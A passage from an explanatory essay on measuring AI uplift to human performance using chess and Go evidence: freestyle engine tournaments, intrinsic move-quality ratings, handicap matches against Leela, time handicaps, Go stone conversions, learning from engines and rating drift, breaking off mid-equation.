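The final alone is poor evidence for this. According to the players' own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), it consisted of one win and three draws, so a single game separated the teams. A score of 6.5 out of 8 is also unremarkable for a tournament winner, since one or two of the 43 entrants would have scored at least that much by luck if all had been equally strong and no games had ended in draws. But among equal entrants, the winner of the qualifier would have had only about a 1 in 340 chance of also winning the main tournament and the knock-out stage, so ZackS was very probably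 stronger than the average entrant.

It is much harder to say why they won. Cramton credited their way of working, in which each player investigated different candidate moves and the two then compared the promising lines across several engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also had advantages that "process" does not obviously cover. Although the two amateurs were weak players without help, they were experts in this form of chess. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the same server, and both knew how each program misjudged certain kinds of position. In the decisive game of the final, Stephen's preparation covered the first 17 moves. By move 16, the time added after each move had put ZackS two minutes above the original 60, while Dobrov was down to about 54.

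Hardware and choice of engine may also have affected the results. ChessBase lists the computers and programs that ZackS used but not those of the grandmasters, some of whom may have had worse engines or slower machines. One entrant played on a computer borrowed from work because his own had failed two days before the main tournament. Entrants also chose their own partners, and the amateurs who signed up to face grandmasters may have been unusually devoted engine users.

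Later events fit the lesson less well. Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, who programmed the engine Rybka, won the third event and then the sixth, the latter with his wife, the International Master Iweta Rajlich, as his partner. According to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Rybka had finished first in the sixth event's qualifying stage while playing on its own on 32 processors. It came only sixth in the final. But Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth event, ChessBase reported, which is some evidence that the 2005 result was not luck.

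One tournament can show that a low-rated team can win with engines, but not that good methods generally outweigh chess skill. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) support part of that broader claim with a larger comparison in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*. They followed the same players across tournaments with and without engines, and found that success with engines was unrelated or negatively related to ordinary chess skill. Selection could contribute to that pattern if weaker players enter engine tournaments only when they are good with engines. To test the effect of working methods directly, an organiser would have to give every team the same engines and computers and assign the methods at random.

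### Ratings from the quality of moves

Freestyle results are also a poor measure of how strong the teams were compared with unassisted people or with engines alone, because both sides have engines. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, avoided this problem by rating the moves instead of the results. Regan and Haworth developed the method in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, and Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) sets out the calculation.

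A strong program first assigns a value, in units of a pawn, to every reasonable move in each position. The model then assumes that the player chooses the best move with probability p₀ and the i-th alternative with probability

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{(\delta_i/s)^c}.$$

Here δ is how much worse the alternative is than the best move, scaled down when one side is well ahead, because people then pay less attention to small differences. The parameter s describes sensitivity, with a lower value for a player who notices smaller differences, and c describes how consistently the player avoids poor moves. (The compendium prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make worse moves more likely than better ones.)

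Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, a tenth of a pawn apart. With s = 0.10 and c = 0.50, which correspond to a rating of about 2,500, the player finds the better move 67% of the time. With s = 0.05 and c = 0.55, which correspond to about 3,050, the player finds it 74% of the time.

The analyst finds the values of s and c that best explain the moves a player made. The next step is to calculate the average error that someone with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. This set is an anchor, and it prevents a player from earning a higher rating just by reaching easier positions. A straight-line formula then gives the rating:

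$$\text{rating} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{average error}.$$

For instance, an average error of 0.0689 gives a rating of 2,509. Regan obtained the two constants from the games of players with known ratings between 2,200 and 2,700.

The method's main attraction is that a game has only one result but about 30 decisions worth analysing, so 50 games provide about 1,500 observations. For human players, though, it may not reduce the number of games needed. The calculation treats moves as independent, although a plan can link several of them, and early tests led Regan to widen the margins of error by 40%. The elite tournaments at Linares in 2000 and Dortmund in 2001, with about 1,600 moves each, have 95% ranges of about ±115 points. The results of 50 even games without draws give a range of ±98 points, but this requires knowing the opponents' strengths, which the method does not.

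For teams with engines, estimating a rating from moves takes fewer games than estimating it from results, probably because the quality of their moves varies less. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) analysed the moves in 129 games from three freestyle finals and obtained a range of about ±28 rating points. Each game has two teams, so this is equivalent to 258 games by one team. An estimate from results would need more than 600 even games against opponents of known strength to be as precise.

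The study compared these finals with matches between leading engines of the same period and with a 2013 engine tournament. The brackets show 95% ranges.

| Games | Rating from all moves | Rating from moves up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3,106 (3,078–3,133) | 3,112 (3,084–3,141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2,985 (2,954–3,016) | 3,056 (3,023–3,088) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3,083 (3,062–3,105) | 3,096 (3,072–3,120) |

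When all moves are counted, the teams were 121 points ahead of the engines of their time. But the engines' games lasted much longer, averaging nearly 30 analysed moves per game after move 60, compared with fewer than six in the teams' games. Leaving out those late moves cuts the lead to 56 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. By 2013, engines playing alone had roughly caught up with the earlier teams. A preliminary analysis of a new freestyle event in 2014 found no clear improvement in quality over that year's programs.

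Even the smaller lead does not isolate what people added. The finalists were the best ten teams in each event and could run several computers at once, whereas each engine in the comparison matches used one core of an ordinary PC. The engines did, however, have more thinking time. A fair test of synergy would have compared the same engines with and without a person in charge, using the same hardware and thinking time.

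Using Rybka 3 to judge the moves could also have favoured the teams, because many of them had used earlier versions of Rybka. A separate analysis by Regan, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used Stockfish 4 to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half of the top 100 for average error. The matching results probably overstate how well the teams played, because their games contained more positions with one obviously best move. According to Regan and colleagues, a player rated 2,500 would match the engine's choice on 54.5% of moves in the freestyle positions and on 50.0% in the engines' games.

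Ratings above 3,000 are also well outside the range used to derive the formula. At the search depth used, the judging program was only about as strong as a player rated 2,700. If a team found an idea too deep for the judge, the method would count it as an error.

### Simulated teams

Simulations from 2024 and 2025 suggest one reason people stopped adding much to engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. This version of Maia was rated about 1,900. Whenever the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

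Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone scored 0.35 against the same opponent. The pair scored 0.54 with a manager trained on game outcomes, which counts as synergy because it is about 101 Elo points better than Maia alone.

A strong chess program did worse as manager. It would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but the team it managed never scored more than about 0.50. The researchers attribute this to the program evaluating each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would be playing it.

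Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions while keeping Maia the same. The synergy shrank and, in the more unequal teams, disappeared under both kinds of manager. An idealised manager that could simulate the opponent's replies still achieved large gains, so Maia, the weaker partner, could help the team. But it helped mainly in a few important positions, which the realistic managers could not identify. As in Keren's experiment, the gains depended heavily on picking the right moment.

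The strongest chess program is not always the best partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built teams in which a coin toss before each move decided whether a strong program or a weak one would play it. The weak program was a version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1,100. One of the strong programs calculated ahead on the basis that either partner might make each of the next few moves, and avoided positions that Maia would mishandle. Its team scored 66.5% against a team that paired Leela with Maia, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. These scores correspond to an advantage of 119 Elo points for the team and a disadvantage of 315 for the program alone. A trial that uses the highest-rated AI could therefore underestimate how much a more suitable one would help.

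Both studies used programs in place of people, and neither allowed the partners to discuss a move. A language model can try to explain its advice, which might make it a better partner for a weaker player. But none of the 28 studies of language models in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey of chess research directly evaluated synergy between a person and a model.

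## Handicap matches as a way to calibrate an advantage

A handicap match measures an advantage by finding the disadvantage that cancels it. Strong chess programs now play large numbers of these matches against people, usually with the program starting a piece down. The results show how precise the method is and where it goes wrong, which matters for measuring AI assistance in the same way.

### Finding the break-even point

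An experimenter chooses several sizes of handicap, ideally so that the favoured side wins more than half its games at the smallest and fewer than half at the largest, and assigns them to games at random. The experimenter then converts the score at each handicap into a rating difference, fits a line or curve to the differences, and finds the handicap at which it crosses zero.

Suppose the two equal players from the earlier example, one of whom has an AI, play 100 games with 15 minutes each, 100 with four minutes taken off the assisted player's clock, and 100 with eight minutes taken off. The assisted player scores 64, 55 and 45 points, which correspond to rating differences of 100, 35 and −35 Elo points. A straight line fitted to these differences starts at 101 Elo points with no handicap and falls by 17 per minute, reaching zero at 6.0 minutes. Because the fit includes games without a handicap,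 the experimenter can report the uplift as six minutes or as about 100 Elo points. Even with 300 games, the 95% range for the break-even handicap is roughly 3 to 9 minutes.

Researchers can also keep one side fixed and vary the strength of its opponents. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, did this with the chess program Stockfish. Copies that calculated a fixed number of moves ahead played copies with preset ratings from 1,400 to 2,800. For each preset rating, Hintze fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and read off how many moves ahead a copy would have to calculate to win half the games.

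Lopsided games distorted the ratings in another part of the study. Hintze simulated a tournament between 420 versions of Stockfish, most of them with pieces missing, and at first obtained ratings as high as 40,000. Excluding games between versions more than 400 points apart made the ratings more realistic, though still too spread out.

### A computer without a rook

In November 2025, 19 strong players played Leela, the self-taught program from the simulated teams, at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela moved much faster, playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

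Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2,166. Its performance rating follows from the Elo formula:

$$\frac{18 + 8/2}{31} = \frac{22}{31}, \qquad 400\log_{10}\frac{22}{9} = 155, \qquad 2166 + 155 = 2321.$$

This is also the break-even point for the handicap. According to the estimate, someone rated 2,321 would score 50% against Leela without its rook.

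The margin of error is large, with a 95% interval of about ±110 Elo points, from roughly 2,210 to 2,430. The individual results (1, ½ or 0) have a variance of 20/31 − (22/31)² = 0.14, so the average score of 0.71 has a standard error of 0.068. Dividing by 0.71 × 0.29 converts this to 0.33 logits, or 57 Elo points. Treating all the games as wins or losses would have widened the interval to ±135 points, because draws make the results less variable.

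This interval covers only luck in the games. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and the Leela Chess Zero team suspects that the field was stronger than its ratings suggested. If so, 2,321 is too low. But players who beat Leela in the first round moved on to knight odds, so nobody who had already won played in the second round at rook odds. This could make 2,321 too high. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, describes a similar arrangement, in which the human could ask for a different time limit after every two games, depending on the results. Adjusting the handicap keeps the games close, but the analysis then has to include the games at every handicap and estimate a separate strength for each player.

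Smaller samples are almost useless. In five games without both of its knights, Leela scored 50% and had a performance rating of 1,743. One of the draws was due to a computer crash, and counting it as a win would have raised the rating to 1,813.

### Why a missing rook has no fixed value

Performance ratings with the rook handicap varied widely with the conditions. The table combines the Jerusalem results with Leela's blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most of these blitz games allowed three minutes plus two seconds per move. The margins use the same calculation as above.

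| Opponents | Time for the human | Games | Average opponent | Leela's score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s per move | 31 | 2,166 | 71% | 2,321 ± 112 |
| Titled players only, Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s per move | 17 | 2,289 | 68% | 2,417 ± 144 |
| Top grandmasters, online | mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 59 | 2,714 | 75% | 2,909 ± 89 |

The figures for the titled players imply a performance rating of only about 2,210 against everyone else in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project says this pattern is normal for its handicap bots. The bots' settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so they often allow an early draw if the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept. The Jerusalem results don't support this explanation well, since the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others 3 of 14. The gap of about 210 points has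 a margin of error of around 230, so it could be luck. Another possible cause is that human underdogs generally tend to score more than the Elo formula predicts.

Other evidence also suggests that a piece's value depends on the players' strength. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2021) fits a curve to expert estimates and handicap match results. On this curve, a pawn is worth about 116 Elo points to players rated 1,500 and 230 to players rated 2,200, presumably because stronger players are less likely to throw away a small advantage. In Hintze's computer games, however, weaker versions of Stockfish generally lost more rating points from missing pieces than stronger versions did. Neither result supports a fixed conversion between pieces and rating points. If the two conflict, I would give more weight to the human matches, because Hintze warns that no program plays like a human and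 the conversion to ordinary ratings required several fitted curves.

Thinking time matters at least as much. Leela's performance rating in blitz was almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, apparently mainly because people need time to avoid its traps. But the blitz opponents were also much stronger, so the comparison changes two things at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, from an open challenge to titled players in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. When the organisers added one second per move to a three-minute limit, Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the added second gave a typical winner over a minute more. Some of the fall may be due to players' practice, because most of the slower games came later.

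A break-even rating also depends on the rating pool. For the slower games in this challenge, Leela's performance was about 2,582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2,860 on Lichess's and 3,036 on Chess.com's.

How the program plays can change the value of a handicap by hundreds of rating points. An ordinary chess program calculates against its opponent's best replies, so when it starts a queen down, nearly every line of play appears to lose, including traps that would work against a person. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) addressed this by changing how Leela predicts the opponent's replies. After examining a position a set number of times, Leela stops improving its prediction, so the predicted replies still include mistakes as it calculates further ahead.

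Joshi tested both methods by having Leela play without a queen against the same opponent. When Leela examined 800 positions per move, its win percentage was 35% with the ordinary method and 58% with the new one. At 20,000 positions per move, the ordinary method fell to 25% and the new one rose to 82%. More calculation normally makes a chess program stronger, but it made the ordinary method worse at playing with a handicap. Joshi reports that the new method added about 150 Elo points against people online.

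Training also helps the bots. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that their networks were trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela, often with a piece missing, played against programs that imitate people. Before these networks existed, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated a Lichess rapid rating of about 2,250 for the bot that gives a queen for a knight. By March 2026 the project considered 2,800 a fair blitz rating for it. Some of that difference must come from the shorter time limit, but the program had also clearly improved. A handicap calibrated with one AI system may therefore be wrong for its successor, especially if the new system copes better with that disadvantage.

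Two handicaps are easiest to compare when the same person plays at both. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). These scores put Leela ahead by 338 and 130 rating points, so giving up a rook instead of a knight reduced its lead by about 208 points, less than Nakamura had expected. That estimate has a margin of error of around 300 points, though, and Leela had better hardware in the second match.

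### Games against volunteers

By December 2025, Leela's handicap bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 105,000 of them by LeelaPieceOdds, which starts with two or more pieces missing. These games seem well suited to calibration because an analyst can group them by handicap and human rating, fit a curve to the results, and find the rating at which people score 50% for each handicap.

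The players choose their own handicaps. Someone who wins regularly will probably move to a harder handicap, while someone who keeps losing may stay at the same one until they win. The games at each handicap would then include too many players who find that handicap difficult, making Leela look stronger than it is. Many also play casually, with nothing at stake.

The number of games can also be misleading when one person plays many of them. When Leela gave up its queen and both rooks, one user rated between 1,400 and 1,499 played more than a thousand games, which produced a spike in the results for that rating group. These games contain almost no information about other players, so an analyst should count each person once or give each person a separate strength in the model.

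With the smaller handicaps, few opponents were strong enough to score 50%, so the break-even point lies beyond the ratings in the data and its estimated position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The Jerusalem event had far fewer games, but I would trust its estimate more than one from thousands of volunteer games because it had prize money, assigned handicaps and opponents on both sides of the estimated break-even rating.

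### Time handicaps

Time handicaps are easier to adjust than piece handicaps. In many Lichess tournaments, players can halve their own clock before a game, which the site calls berserking. Lichess' *Fair time handicaps* used tens of thousands of games in which only the higher-rated player berserked. On average, these players performed 155 points below their rating when they halved a five-minute clock, 168 below with a three-minute clock, and 293 below with a one-minute clock.

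From these figures, the analysis estimated the effect of having less time in games over a physical board with four minutes plus two seconds per move. Halving the four minutes lowers a player's performance by about 156 Elo points, and quartering them lowers it by about 343. The second halving has a larger effect than the first because the player has less time to lose. The 343 figure was extrapolated by applying the estimated effect of halving twice, and it includes an allowance of 30 seconds for moving the pieces.

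Five players then tested the resulting handicaps in 20 games. The strongest, rated 2,217, played White with 1 minute 1 second against a player rated 1,969 with 4 minutes, both with two extra seconds per move. The higher-rated players scored 10.5 points out of 20, which is almost exactly even, but 20 games are too few to rule out an average error of about 150 rating points in the handicaps.

The estimate of 156 points may be too high. The analysis compared the favourites' results with the Elo formula's predictions, and human favourites tend to score less than the formula predicts even with a full clock. The favourites may also have halved their time because they expected to win easily without playing their best. A separate analysis on Lichess found that players who halved their clock against opponents of similar rating won about 40% of their games on average. That corresponds to a disadvantage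 of about 70 points, or less if some of the other games were draws. This estimate could be too low, since people who are good at playing quickly are probably more willing to give up time. Randomly assigning the shorter clock in an experiment would settle the question.

### Handicap stones in Go

Official Go rating systems include a conversion between handicaps and ratings. The European Go Database sets neighbouring grades 100 rating points apart and subtracts 100 × (H − 0.5) points from the rating difference when the weaker player receives a handicap of H stones. For example, a player rated 1,850 is 550 points behind an opponent rated 2,400, and a five-stone handicap reduces the gap to 100. The designers revised the rating formula in 2021, but this rule stayed mostly the same, according to *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

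The value of these rating points in Elo points changes with the players' strength. Under the formula used before the revision, a beginner rated 100 had a 37.8% chance of beating an opponent one grade stronger, while a player rated 2,700, the level of a new professional, had only a 19.3% chance. The one-grade difference is worth 87 Elo points in the first case and 248 in the second. One full stone is worth about as much as one grade, so its Elo value almost triples between these levels. According to the database, this is because stronger players are more consistent.

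American rules are simpler. Under the American Go Association's *AGA Swiss McMahon* (2009), a full handicap equals the difference in ratings, rounded to the nearest stone and limited to nine. The tournament default is one stone fewer, which leaves the stronger player with an advantage, so an official handicap is not always a break-even handicap. The association's rating program, described in Waldron's *BayRate* (2010), uses the same winning probabilities at every level. Labelle calculates that this makes a stone worth about 270 Elo points and considers the figure clearly too high for weak players. The Go server KGS's *Rating System Math* also counts each stone as one rank, but says that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear.

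Go also has a finer adjustment called komi, the points one player receives as compensation, normally for moving second. The Go server Pandanet changes komi by six points for each half-rank of difference between players, up to one rank. In Waldron's program, one point of komi equals a tenth of a stone, or 27 Elo points at 270 Elo points per stone. An experimenter could therefore combine stones and komi to bring most contests close to even.

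### Giving the unassisted side more time

Most work has no pieces to remove, but experimenters can often adjust the time available. They could give people with an AI one hour for a task and randomly assign people without it one, two or three hours. Judges who do not know who had the AI would then compare two finished products and choose the better one. If the two sides win equally often when the unassisted people have two hours, the AI is worth a doubling of time on that task. This method measures the time needed to reach equal quality, which completion times alone do not show because someone who finishes sooner with an AI may also have done worse work.

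Converting this result into Elo points requires another calibration. If doubling the time has the same effect as halving it in chess, the uplift would be 156 points by one Lichess estimate and no more than 70 by the other. These figures may not hold for writing or programming, so the trial itself should provide the conversion by including some contests in which both sides have equal time.

The method suits work that people can keep improving and hand in at any point, such as debugging a program, analysing a dataset, drafting a report or checking a long document for errors. It doesn't work for tasks that must happen at a fixed speed, like a conversation with a customer. Extra time also does little for someone who lacks essential knowledge. A person who can't read Finnish won't translate a Finnish contract well without help, however many hours they have. And if a task is so easy that everyone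 completes it perfectly in the first hour, the results will be the same with or without a second hour.

Even when more thinking time helps, the gains tend to shrink with each doubling. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program for a version of chess in which players cannot see the whole board. With 1/8 of a second per move, the program scored 56.4% against a copy with 1/16 of a second, a gain of 45 Elo points. Doubling the time from two to four seconds gave a score of 52.3%, a gain of 16 points.

 

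*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of serious mistakes in chess, offers the closest evidence on people. Players made fewer such mistakes when they had more time left on the clock, but a small increase in the difficulty of the position mattered more than a large increase in time. Stronger players also gained relatively more from extra time. The break-even time may therefore be longer for novices than for experts, even if the AI adds the same number of rating points to both.

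The experimenter has to assign the thinking time. In the same research, players who spent longer on a move were more likely to make a serious mistake, presumably because they took longer over hard positions. Someone who looked only at how long players chose to think might conclude that thinking causes mistakes.

If the gains from extra time shrink quickly enough, there is no break-even point. Suppose the first doubling of time adds 60 Elo points, the next 30, the next 15, and so on. The total can never exceed 120 points, so no amount of time would make up for an AI that adds 150. Estimates of the break-even time become imprecise well before the gains shrink that much. With a margin of error of 49 points on the uplift, as in the earlier design with 200 games, the break-even time is uncertain by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction if a doubling is worth 156 points, and by a factor of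 more than 8 if a doubling is worth only 16.

The experimenter can instead take time away from the assisted side, where each minute probably matters more. But people need time to describe the task to the AI and check its answer, so a trial with a very short deadline would mostly measure how fast they can do that. If neither adjustment makes the results even, the trial can still give a lower bound, for example that the AI helps more than tripling the available time does.

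## What long-run rating records show about learning and drift

Players in serious chess and Go tournaments aren't allowed to consult an AI during a game, but many train with one. Their ratings can therefore show whether people who have trained with an AI play better afterwards without it. Such a gain is different from uplift during the task. A player who gains 100 Elo points from an engine's suggestions may lose all of them when the suggestions stop, but might make a lasting improvement by analysing games with the same engine for a year.

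In records that span decades, the meaning of a rating can also change, which can look like learning or hide real learning. A two-week trial mostly avoids this problem.

### Training with chess computers and engines

The best evidence that chess computers make people better at chess comes from a period when only some players had them. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) analysed 1.6 million tournament games played from 1970 to 2000 by more than 50,000 players. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. Western European players improved from 1977, and players in the former Soviet Union partly caught up from 1989.

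Much else changed for Soviet players in 1989, so the timing alone is weak evidence that chess computers helped them improve. But early chess computers were more useful opponents for someone playing White, and players improved more with White than with Black. The gains also appeared only among players weaker than the machines on sale at the time. Political change seems unlikely to have produced either pattern.

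Players with few chess events nearby benefited most from access to computers, and the gap between stronger and weaker players narrowed. But players with access also became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders, which Gaessler and Piezunka attribute to practising against machines that rarely blundered.

Newer data from Lichess are less encouraging. After a game, a player can ask Stockfish to grade every move and show better ones. *Who Benefits from AI?* followed 52,251 people through up to 50 rated games each against the site's bots. Players requested this feedback for 15% of games and were about twice as likely to do so after a win as after a loss.

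The researchers measured the accuracy of players' moves, on a scale up to 100, rather than their ratings, so the results do not convert into Elo points. In a simple comparison, each loss a player had analysed was associated with 0.05 points higher accuracy in later games, and each analysed win with 0.05 points lower accuracy. Both associations disappeared after the researchers corrected for self-selection, since motivated players may seek more feedback and would have improved anyway.

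This is fairly weak evidence that players learn nothing from feedback. The correction relies partly on whether players had already discovered the feature, and motivated players presumably discover it sooner. The analysis also holds each player's current rating constant, which could hide any improvement that had already raised the rating. Players took only 53 days on average to play 50 games, which is not long to get better at chess.

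The researchers also conclude that AI feedback widens the skill gap. Without the correction for self-selection, each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points among the stronger half of players and 0.021 among the weaker half. The difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation of accuracy between games, which was 6.5 points. The 1.2 games that the average player analysed would widen the gap by about 0.02 points, and 49 games would widen it by 0.8.

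The two studies can be reconciled. Chess computers replaced training partners that some people lacked, so isolated players had the most to gain. On Lichess, everyone has free access to chess computers, so the differences come from who uses them.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used engines to judge over 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021. The quality of these decisions mostly rose steadily. When powerful home computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, it jumped only among the youngest top players, and it did not jump when engines based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Gradual help from engines could explain the steady rise, but so could better databases and coaching. Nearly all elite players got strong engines at about the same time, so there is no group without engines for comparison.

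### The sudden improvement in Go

In Go, the change was abrupt. The program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. By this measure, professionals improved comparatively little for 66 years, then substantially after 2016–17.

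New ideas account for much of the gain. Shin and colleagues found the move where each game first differed from every earlier game in their data. Before the AI programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on their quality index. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.

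Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment that strengthens the case for AI as the cause. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source AI program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The type of access may also matter. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Go players' decisions apparently improved when they could see an AI's reasoning process, but may not have improved much when they saw only its moves.

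There are two reasons for some caution about the size of the improvement. KataGo resembles the programs that professionals now train with, so the measure may slightly favour players who have adopted those programs' style. Professional Go was also changing before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured the "tension" of positions, which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on each other. Tension in professional games began to rise faster after 2008, when earlier Go programs were getting stronger, and peaked in 2016–2019. But tension does not measure strength, since it is higher in novices' games than in masters'.

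### How ratings drift

Ratings alone would not have shown most of the improvement in Go, because professionals mainly play each other, and gains they share cancel out in their ratings. Ratings can also change even if every player's skill stays the same.

One cause of drift is that players bring points into a pool when they join and take points out when they leave. Suppose a beginner joins a club of 100 people with a rating of 1,200, improves, and retires at 1,800. If everyone has the same step size K, the extra 600 points came from the other members. Their average rating is now six points lower, although they play as well as before. Someone who joins at 1,500, drops to 1,300 and quits has the opposite effect. Unequal step sizes can create points. If a newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated member with K = 20, the newcomer gains 20 points and the member loses only 10.

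Equal ratings can stop reflecting equal strength when groups rarely play each other. Suppose two clubs each have an average rating of 1,500, and one trains with an AI until all its members are 100 points stronger. Both averages stay at 1,500 until the clubs meet, when the trained club scores 64% instead of the predicted 50%.

Players who improve faster than their ratings rise leave their opponents underrated. If K is 20, a junior who already performs at 1,700 but is still rated 1,500 takes an average of 5.2 points per game from opponents rated 1,500. The same would happen in a trial where half the players in a closed pool train with an AI and improve by 100 points. Their running ratings would eventually rise by about 50 points, and everyone else's would fall by the same amount. The gap between the groups would be correct, but comparing the trained players' ratings before and after would show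 only half their improvement.

Players who secretly use an AI also take points from others. Consider ten equally good players, all rated 1,500, who play only each other. One of them starts using an AI that is worth 200 points. This player now scores 76% against opponents with the same rating, so points flow to the AI user until the gap in ratings matches the gap in performance:

| | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
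|---|---|---|---|
| The secret AI user | 1,500 | 1,680 | +180 |
| Each of the nine others | 1,500 | 1,480 | −20 |

An analyst who trusted these ratings would conclude that the AI user had gained 180 points and that nine people had become slightly worse at chess. If the AI user then leaves, the rating pool loses those 180 points and the other nine players stay at 1,480.

Secret AI use distorts the estimate more when it happens inside a trial. If half of the supposedly unassisted opponents secretly have the same AI, a player who officially has it will score 76% against those without it and 50% against those with it. The overall score of 63% implies an uplift of 92 points, when the true uplift is 200.

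### One chess model with two ratings

A rating can also mean different things in different pools on the same day. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict how Stockfish would evaluate each legal move, which let it play without calculating ahead. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 2,895 against people and 2,299 against bots. On a single scale, a 596-point gap would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 97%, but both ratings belong to the same network, so ratings from the two pools can't be compared directly.

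Comparing ratings across the two pools gives misleading rankings. The version of Stockfish that provided the training data rated about 400 points higher than the network when both played in the same tournament. But Stockfish's rating against bots was 2,713, below the network's 2,895 from the other pool.

Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 596 points. According to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the rating against people came from about 150 games. Even if the network scored 90%, the 95% margin of error would be only about ±90 points. The post also reasonably questions whether people who choose to challenge a bot are typical players. A later update says the researchers' unpublished results support the network's strength.

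Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Few people on Lichess play bots, so the two pools' ratings may be on different scales. People also tend to resign in hopeless positions, whereas bots play on, and the network sometimes played aimlessly in a winning position until it drew or even lost. Finally, bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Which of these is right matters for measuring uplift. A difference in scale cancels if people play in the same pool with and without the AI, but a difference in how opponents respond to mistakes does not. An AI that mainly prevents blunders could be worth far more against an opponent who punishes every one of them, so an uplift in Elo points should be reported with a description of the opponents.

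### The unassisted baseline moves too

People also change during a study, even without help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. In the first wave, people working alone got 75.1% of 1,918 sentences right. By the third wave, people from the same recruitment pool, who had more practice, got 82.7% right without assistance, an improvement of 0.46 logits, or about 80 Elo points.

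The value of assistance also changed. In the second wave, the researchers gave some people search results and quotations that an AI fact-checker had collected. This raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, about 34 Elo points, on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. In the third wave, the same help no longer produced a significant gain. Also showing people the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than people without help.

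Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, which seems likely, although people who were good at the task may also have been more willing to come back. The lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that the help had become useless. Anyone who compared assisted people in the third wave with unassisted people in the first would have credited the AI with a large improvement that people made without it. The researchers avoided this mistake by running all the conditions in a wave at the same time.

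### Four effects of repeated use

AI assistance can itself change how people work, both with and without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They recommend estimating four separate effects. Let Y(past, now) be a person's average performance at a given time, where 1 means having the AI and 0 means not having it, first on all earlier occasions and then on the present one. In simplified notation, the effects are

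$$\begin{aligned}
\text{global:}\quad \tau &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,0), & \text{immediate:}\quad \delta &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0),\\
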